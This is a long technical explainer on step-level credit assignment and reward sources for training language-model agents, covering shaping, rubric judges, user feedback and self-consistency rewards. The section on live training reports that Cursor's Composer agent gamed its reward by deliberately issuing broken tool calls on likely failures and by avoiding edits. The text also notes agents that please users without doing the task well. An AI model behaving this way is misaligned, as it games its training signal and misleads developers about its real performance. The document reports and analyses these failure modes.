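Suppose an agent picks the right month 75% of the time, and a booking succeeds 80% of the time after the right choice and 10% after the wrong one. The value before the choice is $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.625$, so choosing the right month gets a credit of $0.8 - 0.625 = +0.175$ and choosing the wrong one gets $0.1 - 0.625 = -0.525$. The trainer can assign this credit before the booking finishes.

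The value models can also learn from old rollouts, which ordinary PPO throws away. In a game of Twenty Questions with 157 possible words, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that took PPO over 100,000. The agent was GPT-2, which is very small by current standards, so the hundredfold reduction may not hold for a modern agent.

Learned values can also be wrong. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on ALFWorld, PPO with a critic scored well below GRPO with the smaller model (54.4%) but slightly above it with the larger one (80.4%). The critic that Gao's team tested, described earlier, was unreliable too. GRPO's crude credit may be better than precise credit from a poor critic.

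### Rewards for progress and information

If the environment can reset to an earlier state, a trainer can estimate that state's value by having the agent try to finish the task from there several times. The share of attempts that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success from that state, and the reward for a step is the change in that chance. With eight attempts per step, a 50-step rollout needs 400 extra attempts, equivalent to about 200 full rollouts. Each estimate would still have a standard error of up to 0.18, enough to hide the effect of most single actions. A person or model must also judge which attempts succeeded, and any errors would carry into the step rewards.

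Another approach measures how close the current state is to the goal. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, use a language model to turn each observation into a list of objects and their attributes. It describes the goal in the same way. For "put a hot mug in the cabinet", the goal is a mug with the temperature "hot" and the location "in the cabinet". The system, called StateFactory, finds the best match for each goal object and averages the results:

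$$\hat{r}_t = \frac{1}{|\hat{g}_t|}\sum_{e_k \in \hat{g}_t}\ \max_{e_i \in \hat{s}_t}\big(\text{sim}(d_k, d_i)\cdot \psi(e_k, e_i)\big).$$

Here $\hat{g}_t$ and $\hat{s}_t$ are the lists for the goal and the current state. The term $\text{sim}(d_k,d_i)$ measures whether two objects are the same kind, and $\psi$ is the average similarity of their attributes. In an idealized case where attributes either match or don't, a hot mug on the table would score 0.5.

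Shen and colleagues tested this on 2,454 rollouts from five text environments. Their error measure is 0 when predicted and recorded progress rise and fall together perfectly. StateFactory's average error was 0.297, compared with 0.322 for the best prompted judge. Reward models trained in a single environment did well there, but their error rose by an average of 138% in the others, which is a serious weakness for an agent that visits new websites. However, the recorded progress in successful rollouts was based mainly on the share of the expert's steps completed, so opening a cabinet counted as much as heating the mug.

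StateFactory also helped an agent choose actions, raising the agent's success rate on ALFWorld from 34.3% to 56.0%. The researchers did not use the score to train an agent. A flight-booking form filled in with the right details closely resembles the goal even if the agent never submits it.

In research and troubleshooting, progress often means learning something. In the guessing game, asking about 25 leaves at most 25 of the 50 numbers, a gain of at least $\log_2(50/25) = 1$ bit. Asking about 1 usually leaves 49, a gain of about 0.03 bits. When a task has a reference answer, a trainer can measure how much each search raises the model's estimated probability of that answer. Open tasks have no reference answer, so a judge has to estimate how informative each step was.

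*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to evaluate the individual steps of agents that repair software. Unit tests don't penalize an agent for reading the same file five times if it eventually fixes the bug, and they give no credit for a careful attempt that fails because of one late slip. The judge therefore applies four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning from what the agent has learned, and avoiding errors and loops. At each step the agent proposes several actions and carries out the one the judge rates best. The trainer keeps the completed rollout for cloning only if it passes the tests.

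In the step-by-step version, the judge chooses before seeing any results, because running every candidate would require many copies of the environment. In another version, the agent carries out several steps along each alternative route, and the judge compares the routes in pairs. This makes differences easier to see, but bad habits can persist within a route. Huang and colleagues report that their method was more accurate on SWE-bench Verified than filtering by tests alone. But the judge could see the correct repair, and the final decision still depended on the tests, so the experiment doesn't show that step rubrics can replace an outcome check.

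### Adding step rewards without changing the goal

A reward for progress can change the agent's objective. If typing a date earns 0.2 points, an agent can collect more points by repeatedly clearing the field and retyping the date. Rewarding similarity to the goal at every step has the same problem, because an agent that stays at 0.9 for ten extra steps earns nine more points without making progress.

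Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The trainer gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is, and adds to the ordinary reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, typing the date raises the potential by 0.2 and clearing it lowers the potential by 0.2, so repeating the two earns nothing. With a smaller $\gamma$ the discounted gains and losses also cancel. Over a whole rollout of $T$ steps, all the intermediate terms disappear:

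$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero once the task has ended, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's expected score changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This holds even if the potential is badly wrong, although a bad potential can slow learning.

The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. If a judge gives a thank-you page a potential of 0.9 and the trainer keeps that value at the end of the episode, agents are rewarded for reaching thank-you pages, even for the wrong flight. The theorem also guarantees only that shaping preserves which policies are optimal under the original reward. If that reward is a judge's estimate, shaping preserves the effects of the judge's mistakes too.

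Shaping also has no effect on a simple version of GRPO, because all the rollouts in a group start from the same state. With $\gamma = 1$, shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_0)$ from every total, so the advantages don't change. Shaping helps only if the algorithm gives different steps different credit. With returns calculated per turn, as in GEM, the shaped return from step $t$ is $G_t - \Phi(s_t)$. An agent that fails from a state with a potential of 0.6 gets a shaped return of −0.6 from that point, while one that succeeds from a state with a potential of 0.2 gets +0.8. The potential then has the same role as ArCHer's value function.

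### DRACO: spreading a rubric score over the steps

Potentials need a number for every state. A judge that has read a finished rollout can instead name the steps that caused it to pass or fail each criterion. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a method from Carnegie Mellon University and IBM, uses the named steps to assign credit without a verifiable reward. It scores the whole rollout once and then divides that score among the steps, whereas RubricEM, described in the previous section, scores set stages of a research task separately.

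In DRACO, the agent makes six attempts at each task. A judge writes criteria from the instructions, adds more after reading each attempt, and merges them into one list. It then marks each criterion as passed, failed, or not applicable for each attempt. DRACO drops criteria that no attempt failed. An attempt with $p$ passes and $f$ failures gets a reward of $(p-f)/(p+f)$, and GRPO converts the rewards into an advantage $A$ for each attempt.

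DRACO then gives each step $j$ a quality $Q_j$, the share of the criteria citing that step which the attempt passed. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the others. The weights depend on whether the attempt did better or worse than its group:

$$w_j = \begin{cases} Q_j & \text{if } A \ge 0,\\ 1-Q_j & \text{if } A < 0,\end{cases} \qquad a_j = A\cdot\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}.$$

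Here $n_j$ is the number of tokens in step $j$, $N$ is the total over all steps, and $a_j$ replaces $A$ for every token in the step.

Take a booking with four steps of equal length, whose qualities are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. This table shows the credit when the whole attempt has an advantage of +1 and when it has −1:

| Step | Quality | Credit if $A=+1$ | Credit if $A=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the correct route | 1 | +1.60 | 0 |
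| Choose the correct date | 1 | +1.60 | 0 |
| Compare only some of the fares | 0.5 | +0.80 | −1.33 |
| Add unwanted insurance | 0 | 0 | −2.67 |

The credits add up to +4 or −4, as they would under GRPO. Training no longer reinforces the unwanted insurance when an attempt is better than average, or discourages the correct date when it is worse. Dividing by $n_j$ stops a step from gaining influence by being long. Unlike potential-based shaping, DRACO does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. If the judge cites the wrong steps, training reinforces or discourages the wrong behaviour.

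Gandhi's team trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated collection of nine apps whose test programs check the outcome. They used those programs only for evaluation, except in a comparison run that trained on them. GPT-5.4 wrote and applied the rubrics in all but the last row. The figures are success rates in per cent on AppWorld's ordinary and harder tests and on banking tasks from τ-bench, which the agent had not trained on:

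| Training signal | AppWorld | AppWorld, harder | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Test programs | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| Changing rubrics | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| Changing rubrics with step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| DRACO with the agent's own model as judge | 81.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |

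The headline gain of 15.9 points, from 69.4% to 85.3%, is relative to the untrained model. Training with a fixed rubric and no step credit produced 11.7 of those points. With changing rubrics, adding step credit contributed 3.2 points. Even random rewards raised the score to 74.0%, so some of the improvement didn't depend on an informative reward.

DRACO also beat training on the test programs by 5.3 points, though not necessarily because rubrics measure success better than tests do. A right-or-wrong reward often gives all six attempts the same score, while rubric scores can still differ, and the agent may have picked up some of GPT-5.4's knowledge through the criteria. The lead shrank to 1.1 points when the agent's own model was the judge. Gandhi and colleagues repeated the evaluations but not the training runs, so the effect of chance in training is unknown.

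Most of the improvement came from greater reliability. The share of AppWorld tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 47.6% to 72.8%, while the share solved at least once rose by only 3.9 points.

Step credit had little effect with a fixed rubric because the agent soon passed almost every criterion. When an attempt passes every criterion, all its steps have the same quality, so there is no basis for redistributing credit among them. Averaged over training, step credit had no effect for this reason on 76.4% of rollouts with the fixed rubric and 48.1% with DRACO's changing rubrics.

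Another method, SALT, assigns credit to steps using the true outcome and states that recur across rollouts. With an older 32-billion-parameter model, it reached 66.2% on AppWorld, compared with 62.9% for DRACO and 35.7% before training. DRACO came within 3.3 points of SALT without using the true outcome. SALT also needed special processing for AppWorld, where text states rarely repeat exactly.

### When step scores mislead

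A step's quality score often rests on little evidence. In DRACO's rollouts, the median step was cited by only one criterion, so one mistaken verdict could move its score from 1 to 0. DRACO measured only the trained agent's success, which doesn't establish that the credit went to the right steps.

A step can also look bad and still be useful. Opening an expensive fare to read its baggage rules adds a click and takes the agent no closer to payment, but it may prevent a costly mistake. A progress score would penalize it, and a judge that prefers tidy rollouts might do the same. The opposite error occurs when a lucky guess precedes a success. (Approving steps one by one can also serve as a safeguard, which a later section discusses.)

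False alarms accumulate over long rollouts, which is a problem when a trainer uses step scores to stop likely failures early. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of the steps in successful rollouts, and its errors are independent. The probability of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is $1-0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$, so stopping at the first flag would discard most of the successes, which are already scarce.

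Sequential hypothesis testing keeps this risk under control by accumulating evidence instead of treating each score as a fresh verdict. After each step, the trainer updates the ratio

$$M_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{p(z_k \mid z_{<k},\ \text{failure})}{p(z_k \mid z_{<k},\ \text{success})},$$

where $z_k$ is the judge's score for step $k$. The ratio rises when the scores are more typical of rollouts that fail. For rollouts that will succeed, its expected value never exceeds 1, and a result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that

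$$\Pr\big(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any step}\mid \text{success}\big) \le \alpha.$$

To keep the false-alarm rate to 5%, the trainer stops a rollout only when the ratio reaches 20. The 5% limit covers the whole rollout, regardless of its length or how often the trainer checks the ratio. If low scores occur on 40% of steps in failed rollouts and 20% in successful ones, each low score doubles the ratio and each high score multiplies it by 0.75. Five low scores in a row would raise the ratio from 1 to 32 and stop the rollout, but a single low score would not.

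The guarantee limits only how often successful rollouts are stopped by mistake. A judge whose scores barely differ between successes and failures will let most failures run to the end. The trainer also has to estimate the two sets of probabilities from rollouts with known outcomes, which on a live booking site means asking people to check the outcomes. These probabilities change as the agent trains, so the trainer needs new labelled rollouts to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%.

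## Learning from users and from feedback in words

Users of a deployed agent see its results and often react to them. If the agent books a flight for 12 July instead of 12 June, the user may write "I said June", correct the form or cancel the ticket. Developers get this information without paying a judge, but its form makes it hard to use directly for training.

### What users do after the agent stops

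Users correct the agent, rephrase their requests, and edit, keep or discard its work. A few also give a rating. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 38,241 real conversations with coding agents and split them into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's message to the point where the agent reports that it has finished. They could link only 6% of the segments to a pull request, a proposed change that a project can merge or refuse. For 4% of the segments, they could work out how much of the agent's code remained in the merged version.

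The signals also arrive late. A user may thank the agent for the July ticket and notice a week later that the date is wrong. A merged pull request doesn't show which of the agent's actions helped, because it can contain work from several conversations and its owner may have fixed the agent's mistakes before merging it.

The users who respond are also unrepresentative. Suppose an agent gets 900 of 1,000 bookings right, and 2% of the users with correct bookings write back, compared with 30% of those with wrong ones. The developer receives 18 compliments and 30 complaints, so 62.5% of the messages are negative although only 10% of the bookings were wrong. If these response rates held for all users, a developer could still compare two agents, because the better one would get a smaller share of complaints. But an experienced programmer finds bugs that a beginner misses, so a coding agent can get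 fewer complaints by serving beginners.

Reactions have to be interpreted before a model can learn from them. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) had the model itself classify the user's next message as positive, neutral or negative feedback. The model was instructed to count moving on to the next stage as positive, but to lean towards negative if the message sounded neutral. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of such messages, and not just whether they were positive or negative, helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

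### A critic trained on behaviour and a few outcomes

Wang's team wanted a critic, a model that predicts from the record whether a segment succeeded. Their main measure of success is code survival:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment that remain in the merged version}}{\text{lines the segment added or changed}}.$$

If the agent wrote 40 lines and 30 remain, survival is 0.75. The training set had 150,290 segments but only 4,266 survival labels, so the researchers added 24 features that a model can identify from the record. Thirteen describe faults in the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Most of the others describe the user's next message, such as whether it corrects the agent, expresses frustration or asks to undo the work. OpenAI's o3 labelled these features without seeing what happened to the code.

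A 4-billion-parameter critic then learned to predict the features for every segment and, where a label existed, whether all the code had survived. It scores a segment in about one second, while o3 takes 17 seconds.

The first column below shows the critic's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a segment whose code survived above one whose code did not (guessing gives 0.5). The second shows how often the attempt the critic scored highest, out of eight at a SWE-bench Verified task, passed the tests.

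| Critic's training signal | Ranking by code survival | Best of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests only | 0.45 | 45.6% |
| Adding real segments, with survival labels only | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Adding real segments, with survival labels and features | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| No critic, random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The last column covers only the 148 of 500 tasks on which some attempts passed and others failed. The critic can't change the result on the other tasks, so its 15.9-point gain over random choice amounts to about 4.7 points on the whole benchmark.

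Even that may overstate the critic's skill. Half of the attempts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and half from Claude Opus 4.5. When choosing among four candidates from this mixed pool, the critic beat random choice by 14.8 points. When all four came from the same model, it gained only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus, so much of the larger gain could come from telling the two models apart. The result also depended on what the team trained the critic to predict. When they used the same data to train it to predict the exact survival fraction, it scored 45.6%, well below random choice.

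Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose training data. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model, which had solved 233 of the 500 tasks, on 3,673 segments chosen in different ways. The model solved 231 tasks after training on random segments, 239 after training on the segments the critic scored highest, and 252 after training on segments whose code had fully survived. The critic's gain of six tasks could easily be luck. The larger gain from code that had actually survived suggests that survival is a useful signal and that the critic captures only part of it. They did not use the critic as a reward in reinforcement learning.

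### The same model as student and teacher

Reducing a user's message to a score loses most of its information. For example, "I said June" identifies both the mistake and the correction, while a reward of 0 applies equally to every action in the rollout. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method that uses the words of the feedback. It works like the on-policy distillation described earlier, but without a separate teacher.

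The model first answers a request $x$ with a response $y$ and receives feedback $f$. The trainer then puts the feedback into the prompt and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token in the response it has already written. The comparison gives each token its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

In the paper's example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the model has reached `range(1, n` and gives the two possible continuations these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

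| Continuation | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+ 1` | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 |
| closing bracket | 0.08 | 0.85 | +2.36 |

Training makes `+ 1` less likely and the bracket more likely. Elsewhere in the answer, the feedback hardly changes the probabilities, so the advantages stay near zero. SDPO makes this comparison for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it can promote a token that the model didn't write. It doesn't have to generate a second answer.

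Hübotter's team tested SDPO on 131 programming-contest problems, using error messages and failed tests as feedback. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Half of the tests used to grade the models also supplied feedback during training, so neither score measures performance on unfamiliar problems.

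SDPO works only if the model can interpret the feedback. Its lead over GRPO shrank with smaller models, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. The teacher's parameters also need to change more slowly than the student's, or not at all. When the two shared the latest parameters, the best score was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. The best score was 48.8% with a teacher frozen at its initial parameters and 49.3% with one that followed the student slowly.

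These experiments involved no users, but *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) makes the same comparison with real users' follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. It reports gains on standard tests of alignment and instruction-following without losses in other abilities.

A user's message, unlike a compiler's error message, may reflect what that user wants rather than a mistake in the answer. In the Python example, the original answer was correct, because "from 1 to n" normally includes n, but this user wanted a list without n. Training on the feedback changes how the model answers the original request, so the next user who asks for the numbers from 1 to n may also get a list without n.

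In long rollouts, trainers can direct feedback at the specific turn where the agent made a mistake. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, does this. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, that one error among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor's trainers therefore insert a reminder of the available tools just before the faulty turn, recalculate the agent's probabilities with the reminder in place, and train the agent towards those probabilities for that turn only. They also applied the method to coding style and communication, but Cursor doesn't report how much the method itself improved the agent.

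### Imitating the revision or predicting the critique

Users want a good first answer, which the agent must give before it has any feedback. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that simply rewarding a model for both its first attempt and its revision often left the first attempt no better than ordinary GRPO did, so they tried two remedies.

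The first has the model revise its answer after reading a critique, then trains it to give the revised answer to the original request. Unlike SDPO, this produces a new answer, which the trainer scores. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct and all eight revisions are. If the trainer compares the revisions with one another, every advantage is zero. Song's team instead use the average score of the first attempts as the baseline, so each revision gets an advantage of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and the model keeps learning until its first attempts are as good as its revisions.

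The second remedy trains the model to predict the critique $c$ of its own attempt, by adding the loss

$$L_{\text{critique}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

to reinforcement learning. This resembles ECHO, the method that trains agents to predict terminal output. A group of failed attempts gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but each failure comes with a critique. The model can also criticize and revise its own work after training, though in the tests the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

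The table shows how well an 8-billion-parameter model did on its first attempt. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles, MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, and LitBench is a writing test in which a judge marks stories from 1 to 10.

| Training | Knights and Knaves | MATH500 | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% | 4.20 |
| GRPO on first attempts | 37.3% | 52.6% | 6.83 |
| GRPO on both attempts | 35.2% | 52.3% | 6.41 |
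| Imitating the revision | 80.2% | 54.8% | 8.80 |
| Predicting the critique | 88.0% | 56.7% | 8.40 |

The gains are large on the puzzles and stories but only two to four points in mathematics. Imitating the revision worked less well when the critique was replaced with a sentence stating whether the answer was correct, so the critique's content did help. However, a 235-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques. They may have passed on knowledge that the small model lacked, and few users would write such careful ones. Both methods also kept a reward for correctness or quality alongside the text, so the results don't show that critiques can replace a score.

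### Scores and hints from the next message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal agent while people use it. After each action, a judge reads the user's next message or the tool's output and scores the action +1, −1 or 0. It does this several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. The judge also checks whether the message contains a useful correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", and if so, turns it into a short hint.

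The system uses GRPO to learn from the score and self-distillation to learn from the hint. It adds the two losses with equal weight, since every message can yield a score but only some yield a hint.

Bad hints can disrupt training by pulling the teacher's predictions far from the student's. The system therefore generates several hints and picks the one for which the teacher's four most likely tokens overlap most with the student's. It also caps the size of the difference in log-probability, at 1 in this experiment, so the −2.20 in the Python example would become −1. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the combined method took 12.5 sessions to learn the users' preferences when hints were selected this way and 16.1 when they were chosen at random. Training on scores alone took 15.8.

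In the main experiment, a language model played three users: a student who didn't want homework to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The user's opening message never mentioned the preference. The table gives the average number of sessions before the agent's first response satisfied it three times running, so lower is better:

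| Method | One agent for all three users | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, an external memory | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, an external memory | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly helped. But for an agent with a single user, as is usual for a personal assistant, changing the model's parameters was no faster than keeping notes. Notes are also easier to correct, although they take up space in every prompt.

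All three preferences concern style. The teaching assistant considered a grading response insufficient if it was shorter than 100 tokens, and the teacher looked for phrases such as "well done!". An agent could meet both standards and still grade the homework incorrectly.

### Training on live users

Cursor has used real users' reactions for training since at least 2025, starting with Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability $p$ of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

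$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model gains by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. (The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length and of later suggestions.) Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of releasing a model and collecting reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

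Cursor later extended the approach to its agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of evaluations before release. Frequent releases keep the training data close to on-policy. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margin of error. Responses also became 10.3% faster, which could by itself have reduced dissatisfaction.

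Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. The team had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer made a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. The team fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Composer also asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the team hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

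Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to get away with, because users who are trying to get work done will object. Users can see a broken tool call, but they are less likely to notice a hidden bug or a wrong number that looks plausible.

### When a satisfied user has a bad result

A user who sees a confirmation page may thank the agent even if the ticket has the wrong date. Training on such thanks could teach an agent to look successful without doing the task correctly, and there is some evidence that agents can please users without doing the task well.

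*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) used past reactions to choose a chatbot's messages. Choosing those likely to get a reply produced the most controversial messages, possibly because they provoked people into replying. A signal that combined length with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a similar problem with its coding assistant, Copilot. Optimizing for the share of suggestions that programmers accept could favour many short, simple ones, so the company also began to optimize for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep.

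A user's correction can be wrong. *SWE-Touch* (2026) inserted incorrect edits into coding tasks as if the user had made them, and 63.3% of the failed runs still contained the conflicting code at the end. An agent trained to treat every user edit as correct would probably defer to such mistakes more often.

However, the coding results suggest that users' decisions contain information about quality. Fine-tuning on code that users kept raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.8 points, although that code was chosen without using the tests. The critic trained only on test results ranked real segments no better than chance. Passing tests is evidently different from being worth keeping, and a user may reasonably reject code that passes, for example because nobody could maintain it.

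Later signals, such as whether code remains in the codebase or a traveller keeps a booking, are harder to get with work that only looks good than thanks or a click are. But they are also harder to measure. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), studies disagree about how long agents' code lasts compared with people's, and the result can depend on choices such as whether to count copied or automatically generated files. Code can also last just because nobody has looked at it since it was written.

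## Rewards the model derives from its own outputs

Some researchers compute the reward from the model's own outputs instead of from outside feedback such as a user's correction or a judge's verdict. The reward can be based on how often the model's answers agree with each other, how confident it was, or what grade it gives its own work. These rewards need no labels. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can withhold the correct answers during training and use them afterwards to check what the model learned.

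### Rewarding the commonest answer

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, trains a model on the very questions it has to answer. The model makes $N$ attempts at a question, and a program extracts their final answers $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_N$. The commonest answer stands in for the correct one, so the reward is

$$R(\hat{y}_i) = \mathbb{1}\Big[\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_j = a]\Big].$$

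GRPO then trains the model on these rewards. In the experiments, 64 attempts voted and the model trained on 32 of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after training on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), MATH-500 and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
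| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, training on majority-vote answers worked nearly as well as training on the correct answers. On another set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its initial majority votes, so it had done more than learn to repeat them.

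Some of the gain probably doesn't reflect better mathematical reasoning. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the middle ones, so something other than difficulty was holding it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. The model may have partly learned to stop and give its answer. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points, compared with 45.4 on the easiest.

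Zuo and colleagues also explain why voting can help on problems the model usually gets wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Wrong answers tend to be scattered, so even when the majority answer is wrong, many other wrong attempts differ from it and correctly get a reward of 0.

Giving 92% of attempts the right reward doesn't guarantee that training reinforces correct answers. Suppose 10 of 64 attempts share a wrong answer, one is correct, and the other 53 all give different wrong answers. The vote gives the right reward to those 53 attempts, or 83% of the total, but training reinforces only the 10 that share a wrong answer, and the correct attempt gets a negative advantage.

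### How a wrong majority takes over

Suppose eight agents must report the price of the cheapest direct flight with a checked bag, which is 210 dollars. Four forget the bag and answer 180, three answer 210, and one answers 195. If the majority vote determines the reward, the four answers of 180 get an advantage of $+1$ and the other four, including all the correct ones, get $-1$. With a correct check, the three correct answers would get $+1.29$ and the rest $-0.77$.

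He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out where repeated updates lead in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let $p$ be the model's probability of giving the majority answer. If training fully optimized the current reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model, the new probability would be

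$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

Each such update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is correct. If the model's probabilities match the shares in the example and $\beta = 1$, they change as follows:

| Updates | 180 dollars (wrong) | 210 dollars (correct) | 195 dollars (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
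| 1 | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| 2 | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% | 1% |

A real training step covers only part of this distance. But if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each step makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. After three full updates, about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain only the answer 180. Every answer in such a group gets the same reward, so training on the group cannot correct the mistake.

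Experiments on single problems mostly fit this account. When He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence, only three runs changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct, and the other 22 strengthened its original preference.

The same team trained the model on 32 problems for which almost all the initial majority answers were wrong, and it still improved on two separate competitions. Training evidently strengthens habits that the model also uses on other problems, including those where its majority answer is right.

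Researchers have tried to make the vote more reliable. The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if the consensus is strong, and labels some answers as wrong. A strict threshold could exclude the flight question, where only half the agents agreed, but it wouldn't help if seven of the eight forgot the bag. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check the answers, which can stop a common mistake from winning, though the correction then comes from the tool rather than the vote. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field still lacks a formal account of when majority answers can be trusted.

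Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Eight agents can agree on a price, but if they each plan a weekend in Chicago, the plans will almost certainly all be different, and each will get only one vote.

### Rewarding confidence

A reward for confidence doesn't require matching answers. Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, scores an output $o$ to a question $q$ by its self-certainty:

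$$u(q,o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big).$$

$U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier in distillation. The score $u$ is zero if the model's next-token prediction matches $U$ and grows as the prediction becomes more concentrated. GRPO uses $u$ in place of a reward for correctness.

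If the vocabulary contains only "June" and "July", a model that gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 score 1.61. The score is the same whichever month the model favours, so an agent that is sure of the wrong month gets the same reward as one equally sure of the right month.

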